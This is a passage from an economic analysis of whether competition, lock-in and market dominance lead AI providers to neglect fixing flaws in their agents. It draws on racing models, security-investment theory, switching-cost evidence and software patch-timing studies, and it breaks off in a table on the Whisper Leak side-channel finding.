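The lock-in and size arguments differ on how much a dominant provider loses by leaving a flaw unfixed. A third group thinks dominance is secondary. They expect providers to underinvest in fixes in crowded markets as well as concentrated ones, for two reasons. Engineers who work on a fix aren't working on the next release, so a rival may release its product first. Some of the harm also falls on outsiders, who can't punish the provider by leaving.

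### When a fix delays a release

In the base example, the fix costs $10 million and stops 4% of customers, worth $24 million, from leaving. Suppose the same engineers are also building the next version of the agent, which now comes out a few weeks late. In the meantime a rival wins over 3% of the provider's customers:

0.03 × 1,000,000 × $600 = $18 million

The cost of the fix rises to $28 million, $4 million more than the provider would lose by leaving the flaw in place. The provider will make the fix only if the delay loses it fewer than about 23,300 customers, or 2.3%.

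Most of that $18 million isn't a cost to society, because the customers who switched still have an agent and the rival earns the profit on them. Society still pays $10 million, plus whatever customers lose by waiting for new features, to prevent $40 million of harm. Racing can therefore cause underinvestment even when every customer knows about the flaw and can leave freely.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) treats this as a collective action problem, in which all the companies would be better off if they all took more care, but none gains by doing so alone. Suppose two providers have a million customers each, and their agents have the same flaw. Customers who leave because of the flaw stop using agents, while those who leave because of a delay switch to the other provider.

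| | B makes the fix | B releases on time |
|---|---|---|
| A makes the fix | A loses $10 million | A loses $28 million |
| A releases on time | A loses $6 million | A loses $24 million |

If A releases on time while B makes the fix, A loses $24 million from the flaw but gains $18 million from B's delay. A does better by releasing on time whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both release on time and lose $24 million each, although each would have lost only $10 million if both had made the fix.

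The outcome changes if the unhappy customers move to the safer provider instead of giving up. A provider that made the fix alone would then win customers worth $24 million and bear $28 million in costs, for a net loss of $4 million. It would lose $24 million if neither acted, so at least one of the two would make the fix. But customers can see a new feature as soon as it comes out and can rarely tell which agent is safer, so competition probably rewards releasing features quickly more than fixing failures.

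Dominance affects this calculation through size and lock-in. A provider with ten million customers would lose $180 million from the delay, which brings the cost of the fix to $190 million. The flaw would cost it $240 million, so it would make the fix. Size doesn't make the fix worthwhile if the delay drives away a larger share of customers than the flaw does. Lock-in reduces both losses, because it makes it harder for customers to leave, whether over the flaw or for a faster rival.

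A dominant firm may still hurry. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* cites a 1980 argument by Dasgupta and Stiglitz that a monopolist will try to outspend its rivals on research to prevent a duopoly. The paper also lists consumers' switching costs among the rewards for winning, so the prospect of lock-in may speed up the race before any firm is dominant.

### How good the evidence of racing is

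It is easier to find examples of AI companies hurrying than measurements of how much they hurry. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) illustrates competitive pressure with a remark by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who said "A race starts today" when the company launched its AI-powered search engine in February 2023. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites press reports of hurried safety testing, evaluations that came only after the models' release, and OpenAI's decision to disband its superalignment team, which worked on controlling future superhuman systems. These examples mostly concern testing before release and long-term research, not repairs to products already on sale, and a company may disband a team for reasons unrelated to its rivals. OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's training delay in 2026 are evidence to the contrary, since each company chose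 to delay on its own.

The second International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), reviews research on AI risks with guidance from more than 100 experts. They write that a company that delays a model for extra testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. More generally, they say that firms which invest heavily in reducing risk "may" be at a disadvantage, but they don't estimate how much testing companies skip. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but Bengio and colleagues found only limited evidence on whether these work in the long term. A shortage of incident reports also makes it hard to judge how consistently companies apply them.

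In the first edition, from January 2025, Bengio's team blamed the structure of the market. High fixed costs, low marginal costs and network effects tend to create competitive pressure that discourages spending on safety, and the market for general-purpose AI has all three. Anderson had found much the same features in the software market of 2001. The 2025 edition also warned that a company on which critical sectors depend may take more risks if it expects that the government could not let it fail.

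### A model of the race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three laboratories, each of which chooses how much of its computing power to spend on research. Faster research improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize, but it also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out the value of all three. Gan sets up the model so that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on research. In the model, they get through the most dangerous stage of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximized their joint profit, they would take 69 months, with about a 6% chance of catastrophe.

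This gap arises because each laboratory wants the prize and ignores the danger that its speed creates for the other two. If the prize no longer depended on speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%. If the laboratories still competed for the prize but each counted all the danger from its own research, the chance would fall to 33%. Rivalry therefore seems to matter more, but when Gan assumes a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the neglected danger explains more of the gap on average.

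Laboratories race faster when they have more rivals. Each uses 11% of its computing power for research when there are two laboratories, 50% when there are three, and the maximum of 95% when there are four. This result assumes that an extra laboratory adds no danger of its own at a given speed. If it does, each laboratory may race less hard, but the total risk still rises in every case that Gan calculates. If one laboratory alone slowed to the pace of the common rule, its rivals would slow only partly, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 57%. Gan therefore expects little slowing from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but lets each choose its own speed.

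The percentages are illustrative. Gan takes the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the share of computing power that racing laboratories spend on research is an assumption. Customers in the model don't affect what a laboratory earns, so it leaves out the pressure at the centre of the decision rule, which is the threat that they will leave. The model's main lesson for ordinary failures is that concentration could help, since a provider with fewer rivals loses less by stopping to make a repair.

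### Harm that the provider doesn't bear

Concentration would not deal with harm to outsiders. Gan notes that even the common rule counts only what the laboratories stand to lose. The base example has the same gap, with $25 million of the harm falling on customers and $15 million on other people. Suppose customers know about the flaw, can leave at no cost, and will pay the provider up to $25 million in total to be rid of it. The provider will then make any fix that costs less than $25 million, but will still skip a $30 million fix that would prevent $40 million of harm. More competition wouldn't change this, because the outsiders aren't buying anything.

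Bengio and colleagues expect the incentive to be weakest when harm is spread thinly, takes time to appear or is hard to trace to its source. They give the example of AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent, where the victims suffer psychological and social harm that the product's price does not reflect. Some harm of this kind may also affect the provider by damaging its reputation.

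A firm also has good reason not to protect itself fully against the losses it does bear. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a firm should spend to protect a set of information such as a customer list. Each dollar spent on security lowers the chance of a breach, but by less than the dollar before it. The firm should stop when another dollar would reduce its expected loss by less than a dollar. They proved that, for two broad families of formulas relating spending to risk, the firm should always spend less than 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss.

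In one of their examples, the firm expects to lose $400,000 if it spends nothing. Spending z dollars divides the risk by

1 + z / 100,000

The firm does best by spending $100,000, a quarter of the expected loss. This halves the risk, and spending another dollar would save the firm less than a dollar.

If the same breach would also cost outsiders an expected $1.2 million, the total expected loss is $1.6 million. The best amount to spend is then $300,000, which cuts the risk to a quarter of its original level. The firm still spends only $100,000, because Gordon and Loeb's formula includes only the firm's own loss. Spending and expected losses therefore total $900,000, compared with $700,000 if the firm spent $300,000.

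The 37% ceiling would apply even to a firm that bore all the harm, so it is not evidence of neglect. It also fits monitoring or routine testing better than a single repair, because Gordon and Loeb assume that a firm can buy security a little at a time with no fixed cost. The provider in the base example sensibly spends $10 million to avoid losing $24 million, which is 42% of the loss. Gordon and Loeb note that the ceiling extends beyond their two families of formulas, but they leave open whether it holds for every formula that meets their basic assumptions. Under looser assumptions, the share worth spending can approach 100%.

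In their second family of formulas, very exposed information can be so expensive to protect that a firm should spend nothing on it. With one set of numbers, spending pays only if the initial chance that an attack succeeds is between about 10% and 70%. A provider might reason the same way about prompt injection if it believed that no affordable defence would stop most attacks. If outsiders bore much of the harm, the provider would give up on defences that were worth buying once outsiders' losses were counted.

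### One provider and several deployers

A provider can also avoid losses from failures that hurt the businesses using its model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a single provider that supplies several competing deployers, such as travel agencies that use the same model in their chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers or it pays a fine, while the provider pays nothing directly.

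The parties move in this order:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to give the model.
2. Each deployer bargains with the provider over the fee for access.
3. Each deployer decides how much safety training to add for its own use.
4. The deployers compete by choosing how much to sell.

Everyone knows what happened in the earlier steps and anticipates the later ones. Safety matters to the deployers because accidents add to the cost of each unit they sell, which is

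a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here n is the number of training examples the provider buys and k is the number the deployer adds. The constant a is the cost that would remain after perfect training, and b sets the size of the accident costs that training can reduce. The exponent β determines how quickly more examples reduce accidents. The exponent ρ, which lies between 0 and 1, makes the provider's general examples less useful than the deployer's own. If ρ is 0.5 and β is 1, then 10,000 examples from the provider are as useful as 100 from the deployer, and adding 100 deployer examples to the provider's 10,000 would halve the avoidable accident cost.

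Each deployer has a target for total training, beyond which another example costs more than it saves. The deployer tops up the provider's training to reach that target. If the provider does more, the deployers do less, so the total doesn't change until the provider's training alone exceeds the target.

When the provider and deployer bargain over fees, they split what the deployer gains from using the model rather than doing without it. Under a subscription fee, the provider's share of this gain equals its bargaining power, so a provider with 50% of the bargaining power gets half. Under a per-unit fee, the provider gets less and therefore invests less.

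The provider may underinvest because it pays for all of its training before bargaining begins and receives only part of the benefit. Suppose there are 100 deployers, each with a target of 100 examples, and every example costs $1. The cheapest plan for the industry is for the provider to buy 2,500 examples, which help each deployer as much as 50 of its own, and for each deployer to add 50 more, for a total of $7,500. A provider with half the bargaining power buys only 625, which help each deployer as much as 25 of its own, so each adds 75 and the total is $8,125. If the provider bought the full 2,500, the deployers would together save more than the extra examples cost, but each bargains separately and none has a reason to pay for training that also helps its competitors. A provider with all the bargaining power would buy the full 2,500.

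In this example the provider's underinvestment wastes money, but the chatbots are just as safe because the deployers make up the difference. Underinvestment reduces safety when the provider does all the training, because nobody else makes up for it. With the same exponents, a provider with half the bargaining power then buys about 37% fewer examples than one with all of it.

Adding deployers gives the provider more reason to train, because the same training serves them all. But deployers also compete away some of each other's profits, which gives each of them less reason to train. If their number rises from two to ten, with moderately similar products and the same exponents, each deployer's target falls by about a third. Total training therefore falls as the first few competitors enter the market, and rises once there are enough deployers that the provider does all of it.

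Rivalry also makes deployers train more than is good for their joint profits, because a deployer with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from the others. With ten deployers in the same example, each sets its target at twice the level that would maximize the industry's profit. Contrary to the racing argument, competition encourages safety in Tsoy's model, because deployers pay for their own accidents and training doesn't delay anyone's release.

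In Tsoy's model, a provider with more bargaining power invests more, which gives some support to the view that dominance helps. Tsoy suggests in an appendix that adding rival providers would lower fees without changing the amount of training, as long as something makes switching difficult. But Tsoy assumes that deployers know how safe the AI is before they agree on a fee, which rules out the main concern about lock-in, that a provider will cut quality where customers can't see it.

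Nobody has yet tested Tsoy's model against data. Its main version has one provider and deployers with identical costs, and it covers errors such as toxic answers and bad advice but not catastrophes. In the model, safety standards can raise investment while reducing profits. Tsoy's main measure of welfare adds firms' profits to the benefit consumers get from what they buy, but leaves out the harm that accidents do to those consumers.

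When Tsoy adds harm to outsiders in an appendix, the best amount of training can go up or down. Safer chatbots have lower costs, so deployers sell more, and this can lead to more accidents because some happen however much training the model has had. Even this version counts only harm that grows with sales to consumers, and it doesn't separately account for people such as the executives in Lemkin's database.

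## How hard it is for users to leave an AI provider

The base example assumes that lock-in cuts the share of customers who would leave over a flaw from 4% to 1%, so a $10 million fix no longer pays for itself. Whether that drop is realistic depends on the product. A company that pays for a model by the request gives up much less by leaving than one whose staff work with an agent every day.

In *Up the Stack*, the Princeton researchers Narayanan and Kapur base their account of the whole AI business on this difference. They start from the Bertrand paradox, the economic result that firms selling identical products will undercut each other until the price equals the cost of supplying one more unit. They think rented AI models come unusually close to meeting its conditions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell models of similar quality at similar cost, and they can change their prices at any time.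 Switching costs are minimal because routing software lets a customer send the same request to any of the three.

Prices that low would leave little profit to pay for AI infrastructure, which may absorb $4–8 trillion of investment by the early 2030s. Narayanan and Kapur calculate that companies earning a 5% margin would need $16–32 trillion in annual revenue to recover that sum in five years. They think companies could avoid this problem through monopoly, which they consider unlikely, or by selling products in which the model is only one part. They therefore expect the laboratories to move from models to coding tools, business software and eventually agents sold as workers, deliberately building switching costs.

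Klein and Leffler's theory implies that easy switching won't guarantee that providers will fix the models they rent out, because a provider with thin margins loses little profit when a customer leaves.

### Models rented through an interface

A business rents a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets its software send text to the model and receive an answer. Providers charge by the token, a unit of text roughly as long as a word. Anthropic receives 55% of enterprise spending on model APIs, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%, according to *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic.

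People who think customers are already locked in often cite a finding that closed models, which only their owners can offer, account for about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026), a commentary adapted from a speech at the European Parliament, blames providers for locking in developers. The figures come from Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, who studied OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models and handles just under 1% of the market. The alternative to a closed model is an open one, whose weights anyone can download and run. Open models cost 23 cents per million tokens on average, against $1.86 for closed ones, and scored about 90% as well on benchmarks when they came out, according to Eastwood, in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren’t they more widely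 used?*

Nagle and Yue list switching costs, brand trust and aversion to foreign models among the possible reasons for the gap, but say they cannot separate these factors. Lock-in is a less likely explanation in their setting, because people use OpenRouter to switch between models easily.

The finding is also out of date. It covers May to September 2025, and by November 2026 open models handled most of the tokens on the same service, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026). Vercel, a software company that runs a similar gateway for companies' applications, published its July figures in *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). Vaughan-Nichols's *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026) reports the figures for August.

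| Source | Period | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagle and Yue | May–September 2025 | 20% | under 5% |
| Vercel | July 2026 | 36% | 8.6% |
| Vaughan-Nichols | August 2026 | 56% | 14% |
| OpenRouter | November 2026 | 73–78% | just over 25% |
| Menlo Ventures (enterprises) | 2026 | 19% | 4% |

Gateway customers have chosen a service that makes switching easy, so they probably change providers more often than most users. The enterprises in Menlo Ventures' figures use open models far less than gateway customers do.

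A provider can also lose market share without losing customers, because the market is growing fast. Google's share of enterprise API spending dropped from 21% to 9% in a year, but its sales still rose if total API spending grew more than 2.3 times. Menlo Ventures estimates that all enterprise AI spending grew more than fivefold. Vercel's figures, however, show customers moving away from Google. Google's share of tokens on Vercel's gateway fell from 24% to 10.7% in July while the total grew by 59%, so its volume fell by about 29%. Most of the lost share went to DeepSeek, a much cheaper Chinese rival.

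Vercel also followed thousands of larger teams from June to July. Three in four changed at least a tenth of their mix of models, and three in five changed at least a quarter. Some of these teams will have switched between models from the same provider. In *Demand for LLMs* (2025), Fradkin found that new versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet took users mainly from older versions.

Companies find it harder to change a model inside a product that people already depend on. Marshall (2026), in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, reports an October survey by VentureBeat of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Some 47% said their company had replaced the model in a working application in the past year. Among those companies:

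- 13% said the change took almost no effort.
- 70% needed at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and 36% needed more than a month.
- 45% either had to rework the application after performance dropped or went back to the old model.

Routing software makes it trivial to send requests to another provider's model, but engineers still have to test the application and often rewrite its prompts and tools. Narayanan and Kapur therefore understate the cost of switching for working applications when they call it "minimal". If a switch takes two engineers six weeks at $4,000 a week each, it costs $48,000. A company that spends $5 million a year on the model would recover that within a year from a 1% discount. A company that spends $100,000 would have to save almost half its annual bill to do the same, so it will tolerate a much worse flaw before it leaves.

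American companies have adopted Chinese open models easily, but removing one can take a lot of work. Smalley's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026) reports that a congressional investigation focused on Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which owns the coding tool Cursor. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which wrote the findings with the House's select committee on China, attributes the models' adoption to cost, customization and performance close to that of the best American models. It warns that removing them could take years, as it did with Huawei's telecoms equipment. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system would take six months, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), which is still a long time to keep using a model with a serious flaw.

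Airbnb and DoorDash told investigators that they had paid the Chinese developers nothing. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models that Airbnb uses, would therefore lose no revenue if Airbnb dropped them, so V in the decision rule is zero. But Airbnb runs customised copies on servers in the United States, so it can retrain or restrict them without waiting for Alibaba.

Many customers can punish a provider without leaving it completely. Fradkin found that four popular apps each used a mix of models, and customers like these can move some of their work elsewhere. If 4% of the million customers in the base example moved a quarter of their work, the provider would lose $6 million, the same as if 1% left. Moving a quarter is easier than leaving, so more customers may do it. If 20% did, the provider would lose $30 million and the fix would pay for itself.

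Price and performance seem to drive most of the switching in these figures. Customers who can change models to save money may still stay after a security flaw if they never hear about it or doubt that a rival is safer. The figures put an upper limit on how locked in these customers are but don't measure d.

### Coding agents

Enterprises spent $34 billion on AI coding tools in 2026, including $24 billion on the AI labs' own agents, according to Menlo Ventures. *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026), which probably uses the same data, reports that two companies hold 70% of the market and one of them takes more than half. The larger is probably Anthropic, which received over 80% of coding spending through Vercel's gateway in July.

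The laboratories' agents had just over a fifth of this market a year earlier. Customers were free to choose new suppliers during that year, but the growth came mostly from new spending, and sales of other companies' coding tools nearly tripled.

Users of a coding agent build up custom skills, tests and permissions, and learn how to direct that particular agent, as Lemkin did with Replit. Changing agents may also disrupt their work more than changing models. Ben Kus, chief technology officer of the file-sharing company Box, told VentureBeat that results differ most with the harness, the code that wraps a model, gives it instructions and controls its tools. He thinks the choice among the leading models matters less. A coding agent is largely a harness, so a team that changes agents replaces the part that Kus thinks affects results most.

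In July 2026 China's industry ministry alleged that some versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, contained a "back door" that could send out sensitive user data, and advised users to uninstall or update it. Alibaba classed the tool as high-risk and told employees to stop using Anthropic's products from 10 July, according to *AI模型競逐白熱化 Anthropic企業市場超車OpenAI* (吳, 2026). Anthropic said it had been running an experiment to detect resellers and people copying its models. Alibaba's decision is weak evidence of how ordinary customers would act, because the company makes competing models and had political reasons to comply.

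American companies have also moved between the two leading AI labs. The payments company Ramp tracks AI purchases by more than 70,000 US firms. Its index published in May put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI for the first time, at 34.4% of firms to 32.3%, and Anthropic was winning about 70% of first-time buyers when the two competed directly. By August OpenAI was catching up, according to *OpenAI narrows gap as Anthropic's Fable 5 loses enterprise momentum* (Chang, 2026). *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (Begeek, 2026) took this as a sign that business customers are not very loyal.

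### Consumer assistants

In June 2026, ChatGPT's share of the market for AI assistants fell below 50% for the first time, according to the research firm Sensor Tower (Hale, 2026, *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*). Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude gained users (Sunil, 2026, *ChatGPT’s market share goes below 50% for the first time*). But the same month, Sensor Tower reported that ChatGPT had become the fastest app ever to reach a billion monthly users (TechSpot, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users*). New users were spreading across more assistants, and many people may use two or three.

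*A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026) describes QuitGPT, a youth-led boycott protesting OpenAI's power and ambitions. ChatGPT's rising user totals suggest that the boycott was small compared with the service's growth. They don't show how many people the campaign persuaded to leave or how long they stayed away, because new users hide departures. The campaign was also more about the company's conduct than any fault in the product, so it is weak evidence of how users respond to a leak.

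A user who switches assistants loses the old one's memory of past conversations, which makes the new one less useful at first, as Kapoor and colleagues argued. Users can also become attached to a model's personality. Narayanan and Kapur cite the #Keep4o campaign, in which users pressed OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o after the company withdrew it, and OpenAI did. Complaining worked for those users, who didn't want to leave, but a security flaw that few users notice is unlikely to provoke a similar protest.

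### Agents inside office suites

Microsoft builds its Copilot assistant into Microsoft 365, and Google builds Gemini into Google Workspace. Customers already pay for these suites, so the assistants seem to cost nothing extra, and Narayanan and Kapur expect independent rivals to struggle to compete. If a rival assistant costs $20 per user a month, a company with 1,000 employees would pay $240,000 a year to switch and save nothing on its suite. It would stay unless a flaw in the bundled assistant cost it more than that.

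Bundling also weakens the threat to leave. A company that turns off the assistant but keeps the suite still pays Microsoft the same amount, so V is close to zero for that decision. Microsoft risks losing substantial revenue only if a failure is bad enough to make the company consider dropping the whole suite, which is worth far more than the assistant.

Menlo Ventures' figures are consistent with this, though they cover business software more broadly. Established software companies receive 91% of spending on AI applications for IT departments and 68% for human resources, and their share is growing. In coding, newer AI companies receive 96%. Buyers may prefer established firms because those firms' AI works better with the data they already store for the buyer, which would be a switching cost.

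Assistants built into phones raise the same issue, since people can use them without choosing or paying for them. But they make it easier to leave a separate assistant. Putting Gemini into products people already use may have helped Google take market share from ChatGPT.

### Agents sold as digital workers

Narayanan and Kapur think the strongest lock-in would come from agents sold as "digital workers". They cite Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, as perhaps the first such product from a major AI company. An agent working with every team would accumulate unwritten knowledge. Unless it could be moved to another provider, it would become an employee that "effectively cannot be fired". Staff might also lose the skills to do the work without it.

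They add that companies will probably resist this product more than any other. Much of the relevant data sits in systems run by Salesforce, Workday and SAP, which the AI labs can't easily reach. Open standards could keep the software that coordinates agents easy to replace, and before signing, experienced buyers will demand the right to move their data. Sellers can also lock customers in with multi-year contracts and prepaid credits, but antitrust regulators can easily spot those.

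Early evidence suggests that many companies use more than one platform for building agents. In an August survey reported by Marshall (2026) in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, 33% of the 162 companies that named a main platform chose OpenAI, 24% Google and 11% Anthropic. Only 17 of the 45 companies using Anthropic's platform made it their main one. Companies are also designing systems that let them change models, 吳 reports, and Phil Leslie of the consultancy Cornerstone Research sees such systems as a way to avoid being locked in to one supplier. If companies design their agents the same way, they will avoid some of the lock-in that Narayanan and Kapur predict.

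The quality of work such as writing or advice is also hard to judge, even after the agent has finished. Buyers rely on reputation and tend to stay with their provider, although switching might be easy. A provider could therefore neglect flaws and still keep many of its customers, without needing a contract or stored memory to hold them.

### Where users are locked in

| Layer | What ties users | Evidence on leaving | Does the lock-in premise hold? |
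|---|---|---|---|
| Rented models | Testing and rework | Gateway customers move work every month, but most swaps in working applications take weeks | Fails for most customers, holds in part for deeply embedded models |
| Coding agents | Custom skills, permissions, users' own practice | The laboratories' share rose from about a fifth to 70% in a year, mostly through new spending | May hold soon |
| Consumer assistants | Memory, habit, attachment | ChatGPT's share fell below half while its total users grew | May hold soon for long-term users |
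| Agents in office suites | A price that includes the assistant, existing contracts | Customers save nothing by dropping the assistant alone | Probably holds now |
| Digital workers | Company knowledge, workflows, lost skills | The first products appeared in 2026 | May hold soon if companies can't move what the agent has learned |

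## Whether dominant vendors fix flaws more slowly

Lock-in makes AI agents less safe only if providers respond by neglecting repairs. The most direct measure of neglect is time to patch, the number of days from when a vendor learns of a flaw to when it releases a fix. Geer and colleagues expected a dominant vendor to patch slowly, but Microsoft had a patch ready six months before the Slammer worm struck. Jo (2017) adds in *The effect of competition intensity on software security* that Microsoft had also patched the flaw behind the WannaCry ransomware two months before the outbreak of May 2017. Two cases can't show how quickly Microsoft usually fixed flaws, or whether stronger rivals would have made it faster. Economists have tried to find out by comparing patch dates across many flaws.

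### Vendors that share a flaw

Products from different companies often contain the same flaw, for example because they use the same code. In *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010) used this overlap to test whether a vendor patches a flaw sooner when more companies have it. They found that it does, and that the effect comes both from direct rivals and from companies in unrelated markets.

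Rivals push a vendor to patch sooner because customers can compare how long each one takes. Companies in other markets do too, because a patch reveals the flaw it repairs, and attackers may then look for the same flaw in products that still have it. In an early conference version, *Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release*, Arora, Forman and colleagues (2005) estimated that comparison with rivals brought a patch forward by 52 days on average, and that the threat of another vendor patching first and revealing the flaw brought it forward by about 24 days.

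A vendor with 10% higher sales of the affected product also patched about 2.5 days sooner, which fits the scale argument. If the same relationship held over much larger differences in sales, a vendor with no rivals would need roughly seven times the sales of a vendor with rivals to patch as fast. On these figures, a dominant vendor could be slower or faster than a smaller one, depending on how much bigger it is and whether it has any rivals left.

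The data cover 2000 to 2003 and many kinds of software. One weakness of the design is that a flaw shared by many vendors probably sits in widely used code and attracts more attention, which could lead every vendor to fix it faster regardless of competition. Sales are also a poor measure of lock-in, since a large vendor's customers may be free to leave.

### Ten years of web browsers

Jo studied a single market, web browsers, and found that vendors patched faster when they had fewer rivals. Browsers are free, so their makers compete on quality and earn money from the search traffic that users generate. Jo's model has n browsers and a fixed number of users. A share B of the users are loyal and stay with their browser whatever happens. The rest divide themselves among the browsers in proportion to how secure each one is. If a is the revenue from each user and φ sets the cost of security work,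 each firm chooses this level of security:

s = √[(1 − B) × (n − 1)/n² × a/φ]

The table shows the result as an index, with two browsers and no loyal users set at 100.

| Number of browsers | No loyal users | Three in four users loyal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 100 | 50 |
| 3 | 94 | 47 |
| 5 | 80 | 40 |
| 8 | 66 | 33 |

Security falls as the number of competing browsers grows because each firm gains less from improving. A firm that makes its browser 1% more secure wins about 0.25% of the users who are free to switch when there are two browsers, but only 0.11% when there are eight. A monopolist, however, does nothing to improve security, since its users have no alternative and everyone who wants a browser already has one. Loyal users reduce security more than extra rivals do. Two firms with three-quarters of users locked in provide less security than eight firms whose users are all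 free to switch.

To test the model, Jo collected 586 flaws that browser makers learned of and patched between 2007 and 2016. They came from three programmes that find flaws, or buy them from researchers, and report them to the vendor in confidence. The average flaw took 100 days to patch. After controlling for the flaw's severity and type, the software's age and the vendor, Jo found that vendors patched about 5 days sooner when they had one fewer rival. The number of browsers with more than 0.5% of the market ranged from four to eight, so differences in the number of rivals could change patching time by at most about 20 days.

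Jo's estimates imply that having one fewer rival shortened an ordinary vendor's time to patch by about 7%, but lengthened it by about 21% for a dominant vendor, meaning one with at least 40% of the market. A dominant vendor patched about as fast as the others when there were seven browsers in the market, but took about 60% longer when there were five. This fits the lock-in argument, which predicts that a large market share delays patches most when users have few alternatives.

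The evidence for this second result is weak. It is statistically significant in the model Jo designed for counts of days, but not in an ordinary linear regression. Only about 76 of the flaws affected a browser with at least 40% of the market, and most of these must have been in Internet Explorer, because Chrome accounts for just 32 flaws in the whole sample. The result may therefore describe Microsoft in one period more than dominant vendors in general. *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security* (Jo, 2024), a later version with data from 2009 to 2018, again found that concentration sped up patching, though less so when one vendor became too dominant.

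### Why the two studies disagree

Arora and colleagues found that competition speeds up repairs, while Jo found that it slows them down. Much of the disagreement probably comes from how they measured competition. Arora and colleagues counted companies whose products had the same flaw, because customers can compare their responses directly. Jo counted all the browsers in the market, including those without the flaw. A small new browser therefore raises Jo's count, even though it puts no pressure on Microsoft to fix a flaw that only Internet Explorer has.

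How vendors earn money may also matter. When a user leaves, a company that sells software loses what that user would have paid, while a browser maker loses the advertising revenue from that user. Consumer AI assistants are closer to browsers, because many people use them for free. Companies pay for models and coding agents, as buyers did for much of the software in the earlier study.

Jo's flaws also came with deadlines. The three programmes promised confidentiality for three to six months, after which they could publish the details. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* found that disclosure raises the chance of a patch at any given moment nearly two and a half times. A deadline pushes all vendors towards the same date, which makes any effect of market structure harder to see.

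Neither study observed lock-in directly. Jo assumed that a larger market share means more loyal users and that users can tell how secure each browser is. Anderson's used-car argument gives reason to doubt the second assumption.

Jo's sample, like many other records of patch times, leaves out flaws that vendors never fixed. Suppose one vendor fixes all ten of its reported flaws in 100 days each, while another fixes five of its ten in 60 days each and ignores the rest. The second vendor looks faster in a sample of patched flaws. If having locked-in customers makes a vendor more willing to ignore reports, such a sample would miss the worst part of the effect.

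### How long repairs take now

Fixing times have hardly changed in ten years, even though AI systems now find many more flaws. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review published in November, sampled 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, one of the programmes Jo used. The median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. It rose to 148 days in the latest quarter, but that figure is based on 28 fixes over six weeks. The number of newly published flaws more than doubled, from 39,638 in the first ten months of 2025 to 89,749 in the same months of 2026.

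The Zero Day Initiative gives vendors 120 days to fix a flaw, and the median fix time is just below that limit year after year. This suggests that many vendors work to the deadline, whoever their competitors are. Like Jo's figures, these medians include only flaws that vendors fixed.

Google's Chrome shows that a dominant vendor can fix flaws quickly. Chrome had just over half the browser market in 2017. It fixed flaws reported by outsiders in a median of 50 days from 2020 to 2023, 44 days in 2025 and 36 to 45 days in 2026. Flaws in reports that credited an AI system took 16 to 26 days. Chrome has been getting faster, while the typical vendor in the Zero Day Initiative's records has stayed at the same speed. The two sets of flaws may differ in difficulty, and Google has unusual resources, so the comparison doesn't show that dominant vendors are quick in general.

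The share of reports that get fixed varies far more than the time taken to fix them. Lbath and colleagues found that maintainers fixed 58% to 94% of reports in programmes that selected and checked them carefully, but 5% to 26% of reports that arrived in bulk.

| Source of the reports | Reported | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Project Zero, 2019–2021 | 376 | 351 | 93% |
| Big Sleep, Google's AI agent | 87 | 82 | 94% |
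| Anthropic, after review by a security firm | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |

The programmes differ in the software they cover, the severity of the flaws and how much time maintainers have had to respond, so the method of reporting can't explain the whole gap. Still, many flaws probably go unfixed because too few people are available to fix them. Three vendors that searched their own code with AI shipped fixes at many times their earlier rate. Volunteers who maintain free software usually can't do this because they don't have a company's engineers. Comparisons of large and small AI vendors therefore have to separate differences in capacity from differences in incentive.

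### One flaw in eleven companies' AI services

AI providers share so many flaws that Arora and colleagues' design would suit them well. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) offers one of the few cases with dates. The two Microsoft researchers found that someone watching an encrypted connection to a chatbot could often work out the topic of a conversation without being able to read it. They report notifying 28 providers in June 2025, though their tests cover 28 models hosted by 11 companies. They held back publication until November to give the providers time.

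The table lists the 11 companies. The exposure score is 100% if the researchers could perfectly pick out conversations on a sensitive topic. All the tests took place before the fixes.

| Company | Exposure across the models tested | Fix reported by November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
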